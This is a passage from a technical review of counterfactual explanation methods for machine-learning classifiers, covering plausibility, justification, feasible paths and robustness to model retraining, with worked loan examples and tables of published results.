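If one model gives approval a probability of 0.9 and another gives 0.1, the score is 0.53 bits, which suggests that the training data near that input were too sparse to determine the prediction. If both give 0.5, the score is 0, because the models agree even though the outcome is uncertain. The score measures how improbable a case is and doesn't exclude unusual cases. It depends heavily on the type of model. Linear models become more confident the further an input is from the decision boundary, even where there are no data, so every model in an ensemble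 could give an absurd input a high probability of approval, and the score would be close to 0.

None of these metrics checks for justification, which requires an unbroken path of same-class inputs to a correctly classified training case.

### Changes that people have made

All of these metrics compare the counterfactual with other people. B resembles several approved customers, but the applicant isn't one of them, and may have no way of raising an income of £30,000 by £19,000. Asemota and Hooker therefore compare the proposed *change* with changes that happened to real people over time:

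$$L(x,x')=\min_{|I|=s}\frac1s\sum_{i\in I}\bigl\|(x'-x)-D_i\bigr\|$$

Here each *Dᵢ* is the difference between two records of the same person, and the formula averages over the *s* most similar differences. Suppose three past customers changed by (+7, 0), (+6, −2) and (+4, −4) in a year. With *s* = 2, A's change of (+8, 0) scores 2.5 and B's change of (+19, −8) scores 19. Lower scores are better, so A is again better than B.

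| Metric | A (38, 20) | B (49, 12) | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity (low is good) | 8 | 27 | A |
| Mean distance to approved cases (low is good) | 22 | 5 | B |
| Closeness, any class (low is good) | 3 | 5 | A |
| Trust score (high is good) | 0.14 | 4.4 | B |
| LOF among approved cases (near 1 is good) | 2.9 | 1.0 | B |
| LOF among all cases (near 1 is good) | 1.0 | 1.0 | neither |
| Distance to past changes (low is good) | 2.5 | 19 | A |

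Asemota and Hooker tested their metric on hospital records, with a model that predicts acute respiratory failure from 1,350 features recorded at admission. The past changes came from a second set of measurements taken four hours later. They used DiCE, a popular method, to generate ten counterfactuals for each of 229 patients. When DiCE could change any feature, 74% of the counterfactuals changed something that had not changed for any patient in the reference data. About half changed a feature that Asemota and Hooker count as immutable, such as religion or hospital ward. Fewer than a third of the patients got at least one counterfactual whose changes had all occurred before.

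Restricting DiCE to vital signs, such as heart rate, brought every counterfactual within the normal range of changes. But DiCE then found counterfactuals for only 120 of the 229 patients.

A second experiment used census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The dataset has only one record per person, so Asemota and Hooker simulated how people's jobs, education and age might change. Adding their metric to the search cut the share of counterfactuals that changed an immutable feature from 84% to 0%, while average validity fell from 0.93 to 0.53. The 0% is unsurprising because the simulation never changed those features. The metric also did not keep every change within the simulated range. The top counterfactual for one 37-year-old man raised his age to 53, although nobody in the simulation aged by more than ten years.

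For an unmarried Black woman of 33, the ordinary search returned counterfactuals in which she was a married white "husband" or a married "wife" from Scotland. The search with the new metric returned no valid counterfactual. Asemota and Hooker attribute this to the model's reliance on features such as race and gender. If they are right, the failure to find a plausible counterfactual is important information about the model, which is lost if a benchmark records only a failure of the method.

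Real records that follow people over time are better evidence of what can happen to a person than a dataset that records each person only once. But they don't show whether anyone made a change on purpose, and four hours of hospital data contain few of the changes that could happen in a month.

### Realism that the model never learned

A search can also produce realistic counterfactuals using a generator, a second model that has learned what the data look like. This raises a fidelity problem because the realism may come entirely from the generator.

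Altmeyer and colleagues demonstrate this with a classifier of handwritten digits and an image of a 9. They used three methods to turn the 9 into a 7, and the classifier gave all three results a high probability of being a 7. The closest counterfactual was almost indistinguishable from the original. Another looked like an adversarial example, an image with meaningless changes that fool a model. The third looked much more like a real 7. It came from REVISE, which searches among images that a generator can produce. All three are valid, so validity can't show which best represents the classifier.

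They therefore compare the counterfactual with the model's own idea of the desired class, which they obtain by sampling:

1. Start from a random input.
2. Move it slightly in the direction that raises the model's raw score for the desired class, and add some random noise.
3. Repeat many times and keep the result.
4. Do the same from other starting points to build up a set of samples, *X̂*.

*Unfaithfulness* is the average distance to those samples:

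$$\text{unfaith}(x')=\frac{1}{|\hat X|}\sum_{x\in\hat X}\text{dist}(x',x)$$

The formula is the same as for implausibility, except that the model's samples replace the real cases. Altmeyer and colleagues also built ECCCo, a method that searches for a counterfactual with a high raw score, low uncertainty and a small distance from the original. ECCCo uses no generator, so its counterfactuals should look realistic only if the model has learned what realistic inputs look like.

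They compared the methods on California housing data, using an ensemble of ordinary neural networks and an ensemble of joint energy models, which learn to generate realistic inputs as well as classify them.

| Model and method | Unfaithfulness (low is good) | Implausibility (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks, closest counterfactual | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary networks, REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
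| Ordinary networks, ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Joint energy models, closest counterfactual | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Joint energy models, REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Joint energy models, ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

With ordinary networks, REVISE halved implausibility compared with the closest counterfactual but lowered unfaithfulness by only 2%. Its counterfactuals were about equally realistic for both kinds of model (implausibility of 0.58 and 0.59), so someone who saw only those could not tell that one model had learned much more about the data than the other. ECCCo's counterfactuals do show the difference, since their implausibility fell from 1.94 for the ordinary networks to 0.69 for the other models.

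The evidence is weaker on handwritten digits, where every method's unfaithfulness was between 0.243 and 0.248 with a simple network. ECCCo's good results are also partly due to its design, since it maximises the same raw score that drives the sampling.

It is also unclear whether a classifier represents the desired class in any useful sense. The lender's rule, income minus half of debt, gives higher scores to higher incomes without limit. Sampling from it would produce absurdly rich applicants with no debt, and unfaithfulness would measure a counterfactual's distance from them. Yet the rule gives a definite decision on candidate B, and telling the applicant about it would be correct. A valid counterfactual remains true even if its unfaithfulness score is high, but a high score is a reason not to infer from a realistic counterfactual that the model as a whole is sensible, which matters more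 to an auditor than to the applicant.

### Training the model to have realistic counterfactuals

If counterfactuals are implausible because the model never learned what real cases look like, one remedy is to change the model. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) generates counterfactuals during training and uses them as examples of what to avoid. One part of the training objective raises the network's score for real cases of the desired class and lowers it for the counterfactuals, so unrealistic changes gradually stop producing the desired class. Another part trains the network to keep giving the original label to unfinished counterfactuals, which differ only slightly from the original case.

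They measured implausibility as before, and added a metric that compares the whole set of counterfactuals with the whole set of real cases, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\text{MMD}=\overline{k(x'_i,x'_j)}+\overline{k(x_i,x_j)}-2\,\overline{k(x'_i,x_j)}$$

The bars denote averages over pairs, and *k* is a similarity that is close to 1 for near neighbours and close to 0 for distant cases. If the two sets come from the same distribution, the expected result is 0. Counterfactuals clustered at the empty centre of a ring would score badly, because they are far more similar to each other than to the real cases.

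The table compares networks trained this way with conventionally trained ones. Negative reductions mean that implausibility increased.

| Data | Reduction in mean distance | Reduction in MMD | Validity, conventional | Validity, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentric circles | 59% | 94% | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Overlapping clusters | −2%* | −28%* | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| California housing | 11% | 63% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
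| Credit card default | 10% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11% | 25% | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Adult income | 0%* | 34% | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Handwritten digits | 6% | −70%* | 1.00 | 1.00 |

(* not statistically significant)

On the four real tables of housing, credit and income data, the average distance fell by about a tenth at most, while MMD fell by a quarter to nearly two-thirds. How successful the method sounds depends heavily on which figure the abstract reports. This paper's introduction cites "up to 90%". The figures cover only valid counterfactuals, so the 50% improvement for credit card default leaves out the searches that now fail, which are more than a quarter of the total. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that longer searches would find more valid counterfactuals, and that the ones that disappeared were unrealistic and made only small changes to the input.

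Comparing the methods used to generate counterfactuals during training supports the earlier argument about generators. ECCCo generally worked best, while REVISE often gave smaller improvements and was more likely to increase implausibility. This is expected if REVISE's realism comes from its generator, because realistic counterfactuals then contain little information about the network's mistakes.

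### Comparing the metrics with people's ratings

Measuring judged plausibility requires ratings from people, but Keane and colleagues found that only 21% of 100 counterfactual methods had been tested with users. Most claims that a method gives people plausible explanations therefore rested on computed scores.

Liedeker and colleagues tested such scores directly. They generated 85 valid counterfactuals from three datasets, about whether a mushroom is poisonous, a person's level of obesity and whether a patient has heart disease. Each of 167 participants saw 12 of them and rated whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The five ratings were so closely related that the researchers averaged them into one quality score. They then compared the ratings with seven metrics:

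- proximity, closeness, the trust score and the oracle score
- sparsity, the number of features changed
- diversity, how unrelated the changed features are to each other
- completeness, the share of the top five features' SHAP credit that belongs to the changed features.

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with overall quality (*r* = 0.307), accounting for about 9% of the variation in the ratings. The other six correlations were all below 0.1 in absolute value.

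The results also differed between datasets. For mushrooms, counterfactuals with larger or more numerous changes had lower scores for detail, satisfaction and overall quality, with correlations from −0.38 to −0.64. Diversity correlated negatively with scores for mushrooms but positively for obesity. No correlations were significant for heart disease.

Combining the metrics helped little. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with five types of predictive model, and on average every type predicted the ratings of unseen counterfactuals worse than guessing the mean rating would. The best type, random forests, had an average *R*² of −0.474. For satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the example they show in detail, one combination of three metrics reached 0.33, but that was the best of 127 attempts on 25 counterfactuals.

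The study could easily have missed moderate relationships. With 25 or 30 counterfactuals per dataset, it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value was at least 0.5. The counterfactuals' average quality scores also varied little, with a standard deviation of only 0.22 on a four-point scale, and all the counterfactuals came from one method that already aims for plausibility. Participants agreed poorly with each other, which limits how well any metric could predict their ratings.

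Even the direction of the correlations is uncertain. The paper describes a scale from 1 for "Definitely Yes" to 4 for "Definitely No" and doesn't mention reversing it, yet it treats high numbers as approval. Understandability has the lowest average, 1.87, which makes more sense if low numbers mean approval. If the analysis used the raw answers, a higher trust score went with worse ratings. The correlations would still be weak, but they would no longer support the conclusion that people preferred smaller changes to mushrooms.

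CounterEval, an earlier dataset, has more varied explanations. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of 30 counterfactual scenarios from 206 people on eight scales, and fine-tuned language models to predict the ratings. In one scenario, a 31-year-old woman with a high-school education is told that she needs a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary. The researchers altered some scenarios to cover a wide range of quality.

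In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025), a linear model predicts overall satisfaction with a counterfactual explanation from ratings of seven other qualities, with an *R*² of about 0.76. The strongest predictors are feasibility, meaning whether a person could realistically make the change, and trust that the change would produce the desired outcome. An extra point on either six-point scale goes with about 0.36 more points of satisfaction, compared with 0.17 for completeness. Without feasibility and trust, *R*² falls to 0.58.

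So people's other judgments predict their satisfaction fairly well, even for scenarios that the model hasn't seen (*R*² of 0.72). But the same person supplied all the ratings for an explanation, and someone who dislikes it may give it lower ratings on every scale. The finding doesn't tell a developer how to compute feasibility, but it suggests that the seven metrics in the later study lacked something important, since none measures whether a particular person could make the change. Asemota and Hooker's distance to past changes comes closer to measuring this, though nobody has compared it with ratings like these.

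### Realism, approval and learning

The computed metrics can fairly be defended as measures of realism, which is different from whether people like a counterfactual. The woman in the CounterEval scenario, for example, could find the advice to get a degree realistic and still hate it. A low rating from a volunteer recruited online is also weak evidence that a counterfactual is unrealistic, because the volunteer doesn't know which combinations of blood pressure and cholesterol are common among heart patients.

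People also do not always learn more from more realistic counterfactuals. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022), 100 people played a game in which they fed imaginary aliens a mixture of five plants and tried to make the pack grow. After every two rounds, they saw counterfactuals, which were mixtures that would have worked better. One group saw the counterfactuals closest to their own mixtures, while the other saw only mixtures that appeared in the model's training data, which Kuhl and colleagues counted as plausible and expected to be more helpful.

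The group shown the closest counterfactuals learned more, and the two groups gave similar ratings in the survey afterwards. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that a counterfactual close to a player's own choice may feel more plausible than one drawn from the data. A simpler possibility is that a small change makes it easier to see which plant matters.

The experiment is weaker evidence about realism than its definition of plausibility implies. Every whole-number mixture of plants was possible in the game, but the researchers trained the model on a sample containing at most a third of them so that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ. Mixtures missing from the sample were therefore unfamiliar to the model but still possible, and players had no experience of real aliens that could have made these mixtures look odd. The result shows that restricting counterfactuals to known cases has a drawback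 when it excludes possible ones. It does not justify offering people impossible counterfactuals, such as a house with 2.312 rooms.

High density or a low implausibility score is evidence that a counterfactual resembles the data, but a developer would need a user study to claim that people find it convincing or helpful. Realism also needs a separate test. For the loan applicant, the developer would check how often people who started at (30, 20) later reached something like (38, 20) or (49, 12), which requires records that follow the same people over time.

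## Whether a counterfactual is connected to real cases

Plausibility metrics measure how closely a counterfactual resembles real data, but the model's decision at that point may be unrelated to those data. A classifier assigns a class to every possible input, and where it had few training cases, that class can be an artifact of training. A search for the smallest change that flips the decision can easily end at one of these artifacts.

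Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, therefore argue that a counterfactual should be *justified*. This means that an unbroken path leads from it to a training case that the model classifies correctly, and that the model predicts the same class at every point on the path. Nobody can query a model at infinitely many points, so the testable version uses a chain of short steps. A counterfactual *e* is *ε-justified* if there is a chain

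$$e=e_0,\,e_1,\,\dots,\,e_N=a\quad\text{with}\quad d(e_i,e_{i+1})<\varepsilon\ \text{ and }\ f(e_i)=f(e)$$

where *a* is a correctly classified training case. The tester can invent the points in between, and only the last one has to be real.

Suppose a lender's model uses only net savings, in thousands of pounds. It approves applicants with savings from 2.0 to 2.2 or of at least 5, and the approved training cases are at 6, 7 and 8. For an applicant at 1, the nearest counterfactual is 2.0, which is valid and close. But no chain with ε = 0.1 connects it to any of those training cases, because the model rejects everyone between 2.2 and 5. The nearest justified counterfactual is 5.0, which is four times as far from the applicant.

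A counterfactual can be justified without being plausible, and the reverse. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) treats the two criteria as complementary. To score plausibility, which it calls proximity, it divides the counterfactual's distance to the nearest correctly classified case of its class by that case's distance to its own nearest neighbour in the class.

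| Counterfactual | Plausibility ratio (low is good) | Justified with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 4 | no |
| 5.0 | 1 | yes |
| 1,000 | 992 | yes |
| 6.5, if the model refused 6.3 to 6.7 except for 6.45 to 6.55 | 0.5 | no |

A counterfactual with savings of a million pounds is justified, but it looks nothing like the approved customers. The counterfactual at 6.5 lies between two approved customers but is not justified, because the model rejects some values between it and each of them.

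### Searching for unsupported regions

Laugel and colleagues look for such pockets with a procedure called *Local Risk Assessment*, which explores the surroundings of one input:

1. Find the nearest training case that the model correctly assigns to the other class, and draw a ball around the input that just reaches it. The nearest counterfactual must lie in this ball, because that training case is itself a counterfactual.
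2. Sample many random inputs in the ball and keep those that the model assigns to the other class.
3. Group them by linking any two that are less than ε apart. The group containing the training case is justified.
4. If other groups remain, sample the shell between the ball and the next-nearest correctly classified case, and check whether the new points link any of those groups to a training case. Repeat with wider shells, since a region can curve out of the ball and reach a real case outside it.
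5. Count a group as unjustified once it stops growing without reaching a training case. The *risk* is the unjustified share of the inputs kept in step 2.

For the applicant at 1, the ball runs from −4 to 6. Out of 1,000 random points, about 20 land in the pocket and about 100 between 5 and 6, so the risk is 20/120, or about 17%. The next shell covers −5 to −4 and 6 to 7, which adds no points to the pocket.

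The result depends on the number of samples and on ε. With 50 samples, there is a 36% chance that none lands in the pocket. An ε above 2.8 would let the chain jump from 2.2 to 5, so the pocket would count as justified. Laugel and colleagues set ε to the largest distance between any sampled point and its nearest neighbour, so ε shrinks as the sample grows.

They applied the procedure to random forests of 200 trees and one support vector machine (SVM). They then checked the counterfactuals that three methods produced for cases with a risk above 25%. Growing Spheres looks for the closest counterfactual, HCLS for the one with the highest model confidence within a fixed distance, and LORE for one that changes few features.

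| Data and model | Cases with unjustified counterfactuals nearby | Average risk | Justified, Growing Spheres | Justified, HCLS | Justified, LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, forest | 41% | 0.05% | 63% | 63% | 70% |
| Half-moons (synthetic), forest | 37% | 7.0% | 67% | 83% | 83% |
| Boston house prices, SVM | 29% | 6.1% | 93% | 95% | 100% |
| Boston house prices, forest | 63% | 16.0% | 84% | 86% | 100% |
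| Reoffending records, forest | 81% | 26.6% | 94% | 94% | 98% |

Between 29% and 81% of cases had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby, and in risky areas as few as 63% of the generated counterfactuals were justified. The 63% comes from the iris data, where the reported average risk of 0.05% is probably a misprint for 5%, because a single flower with a risk of 25% would lift the average for all 150 above 0.15%. Even if the average is 5%, at most a fifth of the flowers can be that risky, so the 63% is probably based on very few cases. On the reoffending data, where pockets were most common, all three methods mostly avoided them.

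These 2019 results come from small tabular datasets, so they show that the problem occurs but not how common it is in current models. The type of model matters, since the same Boston data gave 63% with a forest and 29% with an SVM. A follow-up, *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanations In Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019), confirms that the learning algorithm has a large effect and finds that methods can reduce the risk by accepting counterfactuals further from the input.

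### What passes the test without deserving to

A logistic regression can never fail this test, because its boundary is flat and everything on the approved side forms one connected region. A single correctly approved training case therefore justifies every counterfactual in that region, including the millionaire.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training case, also passes by design, because the straight line from any input to its closest training case stays within the area where the model copies that case. But suppose a clerk mislabels one defaulter at 2.1 as a good borrower. The classifier will approve applicants around 2.1, and those approvals will count as justified because they connect to the mislabelled case. Requiring links to several training cases would help, but it would also penalise correct decisions about rare kinds of people.

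Laugel and colleagues doubt that unjustified regions are simply a symptom of overfitting, because a nearest-neighbour classifier memorises its training data and still has none. *Generalizability vs. Counterfactual Explainability Trade-Off* (2025) links overfitting to the ability to generate counterfactuals. This doesn't settle whether overfitting causes unjustified regions, because a small region that the classifier assigns to another class by accident makes a counterfactual easier to find whether or not it is connected to a real case.

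Adversarial examples may also pass this test, as ongoing experiments mentioned by Laugel and colleagues suggest. If an image of a 9 with a few meaningless changes gets the label 7, a path of equally meaningless images may connect it to a real 7, because the definition doesn't require those images to look like anything. More features also give a path more ways around a gap. The pocket at 2.0 is isolated only because the path can't leave the savings axis, and a second feature might let it go around.

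Adding features also makes pockets harder to find. A pocket that spans a tenth of the range of each of ten features fills one ten-billionth of the space, so random sampling will almost certainly miss it. Laugel and colleagues designed the procedure for low-dimensional tables and left higher dimensions to future work. A feature such as marital status has no small steps, so the tester has to decide which jumps to allow. The test also needs the training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

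### A bad explanation or a bad model

The lender's model does approve applicants at 2.0, so the counterfactual is true of the model. Laugel and colleagues object to such counterfactuals because an explanation unsupported by any existing medical case would be useless or even dangerous to a user such as a physician. But an auditor would want to see the lender's counterfactual, because it shows that the lender approves a group of people for no known reason.

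The approvals may still be right, since a useful model has to generalise beyond its training cases and people with £2,100 in savings might be good borrowers. "Unjustified" means only that no training case supports the decision. The lender would need repayment records from such people to find out whether the decision is wrong.

Filtering out unsupported counterfactuals can hide a model's defects. Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, look for the closest counterfactual where real cases of the desired class are sufficiently dense. They prove that the result doesn't depend on the model if it correctly classifies both the applicant and the closest sufficiently dense point. A justification filter can have a similar effect. If a second lender's model lacks the pocket but is otherwise identical, both lenders will tell the applicant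 to aim for 5.0, and their explanations won't reveal the difference between the models. A developer can avoid this by reporting both the nearest counterfactual and the nearest justified one, which here are 2.0 and 5.0.

### Feasible paths from the applicant

Justification concerns what lies on the other side of the decision boundary. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) addresses the separate problem of how an applicant would get there. In its example, a low-skilled mortgage applicant is told to double their salary, which may be hard without first gaining skills.

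FACE builds a graph in which each training case is a node, and links cases that are close together. The user can forbid certain links, such as those that change someone's sex or make them younger. Each remaining link gets a length that grows where data are sparse:

$$w_{ij}=-\log\hat p\Bigl(\frac{x_i+x_j}{2}\Bigr)\cdot\|x_i-x_j\|$$

Here *p̂* is the estimated density at the midpoint of the link. FACE then finds the shortest route to any case that the model assigns to the desired class with enough confidence and that lies in a dense enough region. For example, a direct link of length 4 through a density of 0.01 costs 4.6 × 4 ≈ 18, while a detour of length 6 through a density of 0.2 costs 1.6 × 6 ≈ 10, so FACE prefers the detour. (The density has to stay below 1, or the cost becomes negative, and that depends on the units of the data.)

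A counterfactual can have a feasible path and still be unjustified. FACE selects endpoints by the model's confidence without checking their true labels, so it could choose a refused customer at 2.1 whom the model wrongly approves. A correctly classified endpoint is itself the real case that justifies the counterfactual, but restricting the search to training cases can make the suggested change larger than necessary. The applicant at 1 would have to reach 6, although 5 is enough. Artelt and Hammer consider this a major drawback where data are sparse. Zhu and colleagues accept it in a simpler method, which returns the nearest training case with a different label. This counterfactual is always a real case, but it may not be valid if the model misclassifies that case.

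Poyiadzi and colleagues demonstrated FACE on a synthetic dataset and on handwritten digits, where the path from a 0 to an 8 passed through other zeros. They left open whether the paths match changes that people make. Every node is a different person, so nobody may have followed a given path, even a dense one.

### What later methods do with paths

FACE is still in use, and *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) covers it. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) builds the path differently, step by step towards a known counterfactual, and offers two rules for each step. The strict rule requires every point along the step to be dense enough, while the looser one requires only a high enough average. A step with a density of 0.5 along half its length and 0 along the other half averages 0.25, so with a threshold of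 0.2 it passes the looser rule despite crossing an empty gap.

*Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (Valero-Leal, Larrañaga and Bielza, 2025) presents DAACE, a method that replaces the training cases with a learned density of the data. DAACE plans a route through that density as a robot would plan a route around obstacles. It therefore never has to show an applicant another customer's record or store FACE's graph, which would take about 80 gigabytes for 100,000 cases.

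On 15 synthetic datasets, DAACE found shorter density-weighted paths than FACE, even when FACE had the true density and DAACE only an estimate. This is unsurprising, since DAACE directly minimises path length and can place points anywhere, while FACE had to choose among 1,000 cases. A DAACE variant that estimates density with a Bayesian network did better than a comparable version of FACE only when the penalty for sparse regions was low. The comparison measures path length, so it doesn't show whether anyone could follow the paths.

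A path can also cross the boundary more than once. If the applicant at 1 saves steadily towards 5, the lender would approve them at 2.1 and refuse them at 3. *The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse* (Yueksel, 2026) distinguishes advice whose path touches the approved region from advice that ends inside it. The paper studies the simplest kind of advice, a single step in the direction that raises the score fastest, just long enough to reach the boundary if the score rose at a constant rate. If the score is −1 and rises by 1 per unit, the step has length 1. If that rate falls by 0.4 per unit, the score at the end is −0.2, and the lender still refuses the applicant.

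Across 80 small models, the share of steps that succeeded correlated at 0.985 with the share of cases where the slope was increasing. Yueksel recommends checking points along the line if the extra queries are feasible. For the applicant at 1, that search would stop at the first crossing, the pocket at 2.0.

Several other recent methods could produce counterfactuals in the same pocket. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) starts with a path from an image to an example of the desired class. This doesn't guarantee that the counterfactual is connected to that example, because the method repeatedly moves the endpoint to the point on the path closest to the original that already has the desired class. With the lender's model, that rule would move the endpoint from 6 to 2.0. *CounterFlowNet* (2026) builds a counterfactual by changing one feature after another and blocks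 changes to immutable features. Its training reward depends on the finished counterfactual, so the intermediate stages needn't be states that a person could pass through.

*FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) uses "feasible" to mean that a counterfactual obeys rules about cause and effect, such as the rule that a higher degree requires a higher age. It adds the local outlier factor to avoid sparse regions, but its definition does not require a path in either direction. The paper also computes the outlier factor among the counterfactuals, so a generator that put all of them between 2.0 and 2.2 could get a good score.

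*Counterfactual Maps* (2026) divides the input space into decision regions and returns the closest point in any region of the desired class. It reports that heuristic methods overestimate the smallest necessary change by a factor of up to 4.8. By that measure, a method that avoided the pocket and told the applicant to aim for 5.0 would overestimate the change by a factor of 4. A tester could also use the map to test justification exactly, without sampling, by merging adjoining regions of the same class and checking whether each merged region contains a correctly classified training case.

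## Whether a counterfactual survives a change of model

An applicant may need months to follow a counterfactual, and the lender may retrain its model in the meantime. For example, the lender that doubles income and subtracts debt, both in tens of thousands of pounds, told an applicant who owes £10,000 to earn £45,000, which gives exactly the required score of 8. If the retrained model multiplies income by 1.9 instead of 2, the applicant who returns earning £45,000 scores 7.55 and is refused again. The closest counterfactual always has this weakness because it lies on the decision boundary.

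The robustness of a counterfactual *x′* to model change is the probability that it stays valid when a changed model *f* replaces the old one:

$$R_Q(x')=\Pr_{f\sim Q}\bigl[f \text{ gives } x' \text{ the desired output}\bigr]$$

*Q* specifies which changed models are possible and how likely each one is. Suppose the new multiplier is equally likely to be 1.8, 1.9, 2, 2.1 or 2.2. Three of the five models approve an income of £45,000, so its robustness is 0.6. All five approve £50,000, so its robustness is 1. But if the multiplier could also fall to 1.5, that model would reject £50,000. A robustness score therefore means little unless the paper states *Q*.

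Researchers also use "robustness" for three other properties, which Kinjo (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization*, illustrates with loans:

- **Imperfect execution.** An applicant who needs to earn £5,000 more manages only £4,800, and should still get the loan.
- **Choice among equally accurate models.** One model requires £5,000 more and another £15,000, so the advice depends on which one the lender happened to deploy.
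- **Small changes in the input.** Two applicants with nearly identical finances should get similar advice. This is stability, applied to counterfactuals.

### Eight kinds of change

Researchers have usually tested each method against changed models of their own choosing, so the published scores are not comparable. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, ran eight methods through the same test:

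1. Train five neural networks on each of four datasets, which cover breast tumours, diabetes, wine quality and home-equity credit (HELOC).
2. For each network, take up to 250 test cases with an unfavourable prediction, and have every method generate one counterfactual per case.
3. Make 25 variants of the network for each of eight kinds of change, or 200 variants per network.
4. Leave the counterfactuals as they are and count how many variants still give them the desired class.

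| Kind of change | How the variants differ | Test predictions that change |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | trained on a random resample of the data | 4.92% |
| Architecture | different width or depth | 4.69% |
| New initialization | different random starting weights | 4.57% |
| Label update | 1–10% of training labels flipped | 3.69% |
| Training configuration | different optimiser settings | 3.10% |
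| Data addition | extra training cases | 2.18% |
| Data deletion | 1–10% of training cases removed | 1.87% |
| Bounded parameter change | small random changes to the weights | 0.95% |

Two of the methods are baselines. One returns the nearest training case that the model assigns to the desired class, and the other uses Wachter and colleagues' search for a small change to the input. The other six are designed for robustness. APΔS and RNCE account for small changes to the network's weights. ROAR-LIME accounts for the worst change, up to a set limit, in the coefficients of a LIME model. RBR accounts for shifts in the data near the decision boundary. BetaRCE trains 32 more networks and searches for a counterfactual that nearly all of them are likely to assign to the desired class. RobX moves the counterfactual towards a training case where the current model's predictions are favourable and steady.

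On the breast tumour data, 94% of APΔS's counterfactuals survived bounded parameter changes, but only 11% survived a new initialization and 16% a new architecture. The Wachter baseline's survival rate ranged from 96% under bounded changes to 50% under a new initialization. APΔS does best on bounded changes, which it was built for and which alter the fewest predictions.

Retraining from a new initialization changed under 5% of ordinary predictions on average but invalidated 89% of these counterfactuals. The counterfactuals lie near the decision boundary, where models' predictions differ most, but that alone might be expected to invalidate only about half of them. Searching for the smallest change probably also selects inputs that get the desired prediction because of peculiarities in one network that other networks don't share.

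Three methods held up much better. In every combination of dataset and kind of model change, BetaRCE stayed above 91%, RNCE at 95% or more, and RobX at 99.4% or more.

### The end-to-end score

Those percentages count only counterfactuals that were valid for the original model. Kostrzewa and Zięba call this figure empirical robustness, and they also report coverage, the share of requests for which a method returns any counterfactual, and base validity, the share of those that the original model accepts. Multiplying all three gives *end-to-end robustness*. These are the results for wine quality, averaged over the eight kinds of change:

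| Method | Coverage | Base validity | Empirical robustness | End-to-end robustness | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APΔS | 99.8% | 100% | 95.7% | 95.5% | 0.236 |
| Wachter baseline | 100% | 100% | 60.2% | 60.2% | 0.306 |
| RBR | 100% | 99.0% | 76.5% | 75.7% | 0.331 |
| ROAR-LIME | 100% | 72.8% | 93.1% | 67.8% | 0.407 |
| BetaRCE | 100% | 100% | 97.1% | 97.1% | 0.528 |
| Nearest training case | 100% | 100% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 0.719 |
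| RobX, balanced | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.802 |
| RNCE | 100% | 100% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 0.857 |
| RobX, strict | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.300 |

ROAR-LIME's end-to-end score is 1 × 0.728 × 0.931 = 0.678. Of 1,000 requests, all get an answer, 728 get one that works on the current model, and about 678 get one that still works after an average model change. The 93.1% empirical robustness excludes the 272 answers that never worked. ROAR-LIME is 11 points ahead of the nearest training case on empirical robustness but 14 points behind it end to end. A method that answered only the easiest 1% of requests could score 100% on empirical robustness, but its end-to-end score would be 1%.

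### The price in distance

End-to-end robustness does not measure how much a person would have to change to follow the advice. A lender that told every applicant to earn a million pounds would get a nearly perfect score, so the distance between the applicant's current features and the recommended ones has to be reported with the robustness score. Kostrzewa and Zięba calculate this distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread and averaging the results.

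On all four datasets, APΔS gave the closest counterfactuals and the strict version of RobX gave the farthest and most robust ones. On HELOC, the strict version required 43% more change than the other version of RobX without being more robust, since both scored 100.0%. Distance also does not guarantee robustness, since on wine quality the nearest training case was farther away than BetaRCE's counterfactual but failed more often.

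Robust advice can also burden some groups more than others. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) tested three robust methods on 39 datasets and found that more robust advice tends to lead people to regions where favourable outcomes dominate the data. These regions usually reflect what the majority group does. One of the paper's measures, social burden, multiplies each group's rejection rate by the average distance its rejected members have to cover, and takes the largest gap between groups. If a lender rejects 20% of one group at an average distance of 2 and 50% of another at a distance of 3, the products are 0.4 and 1.5, so the social burden is 1.1. In most settings, this gap was larger when more of the advice survived. Some methods kept widening it after the survival rate had reached its maximum.

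### What a formal guarantee covers

RNCE certifies that a counterfactual stays valid however the network's weights change, as long as no weight changes by more than 0.005. APΔS gives a probabilistic version by testing 1,378 random weight changes of that size. If fewer than 99.5% of such changes left the counterfactual valid, it would pass every test with a probability of at most 0.995¹³⁷⁸, or about 0.001. A counterfactual that passes therefore stays valid under at least 99.5% of such changes, with 99.9% confidence.

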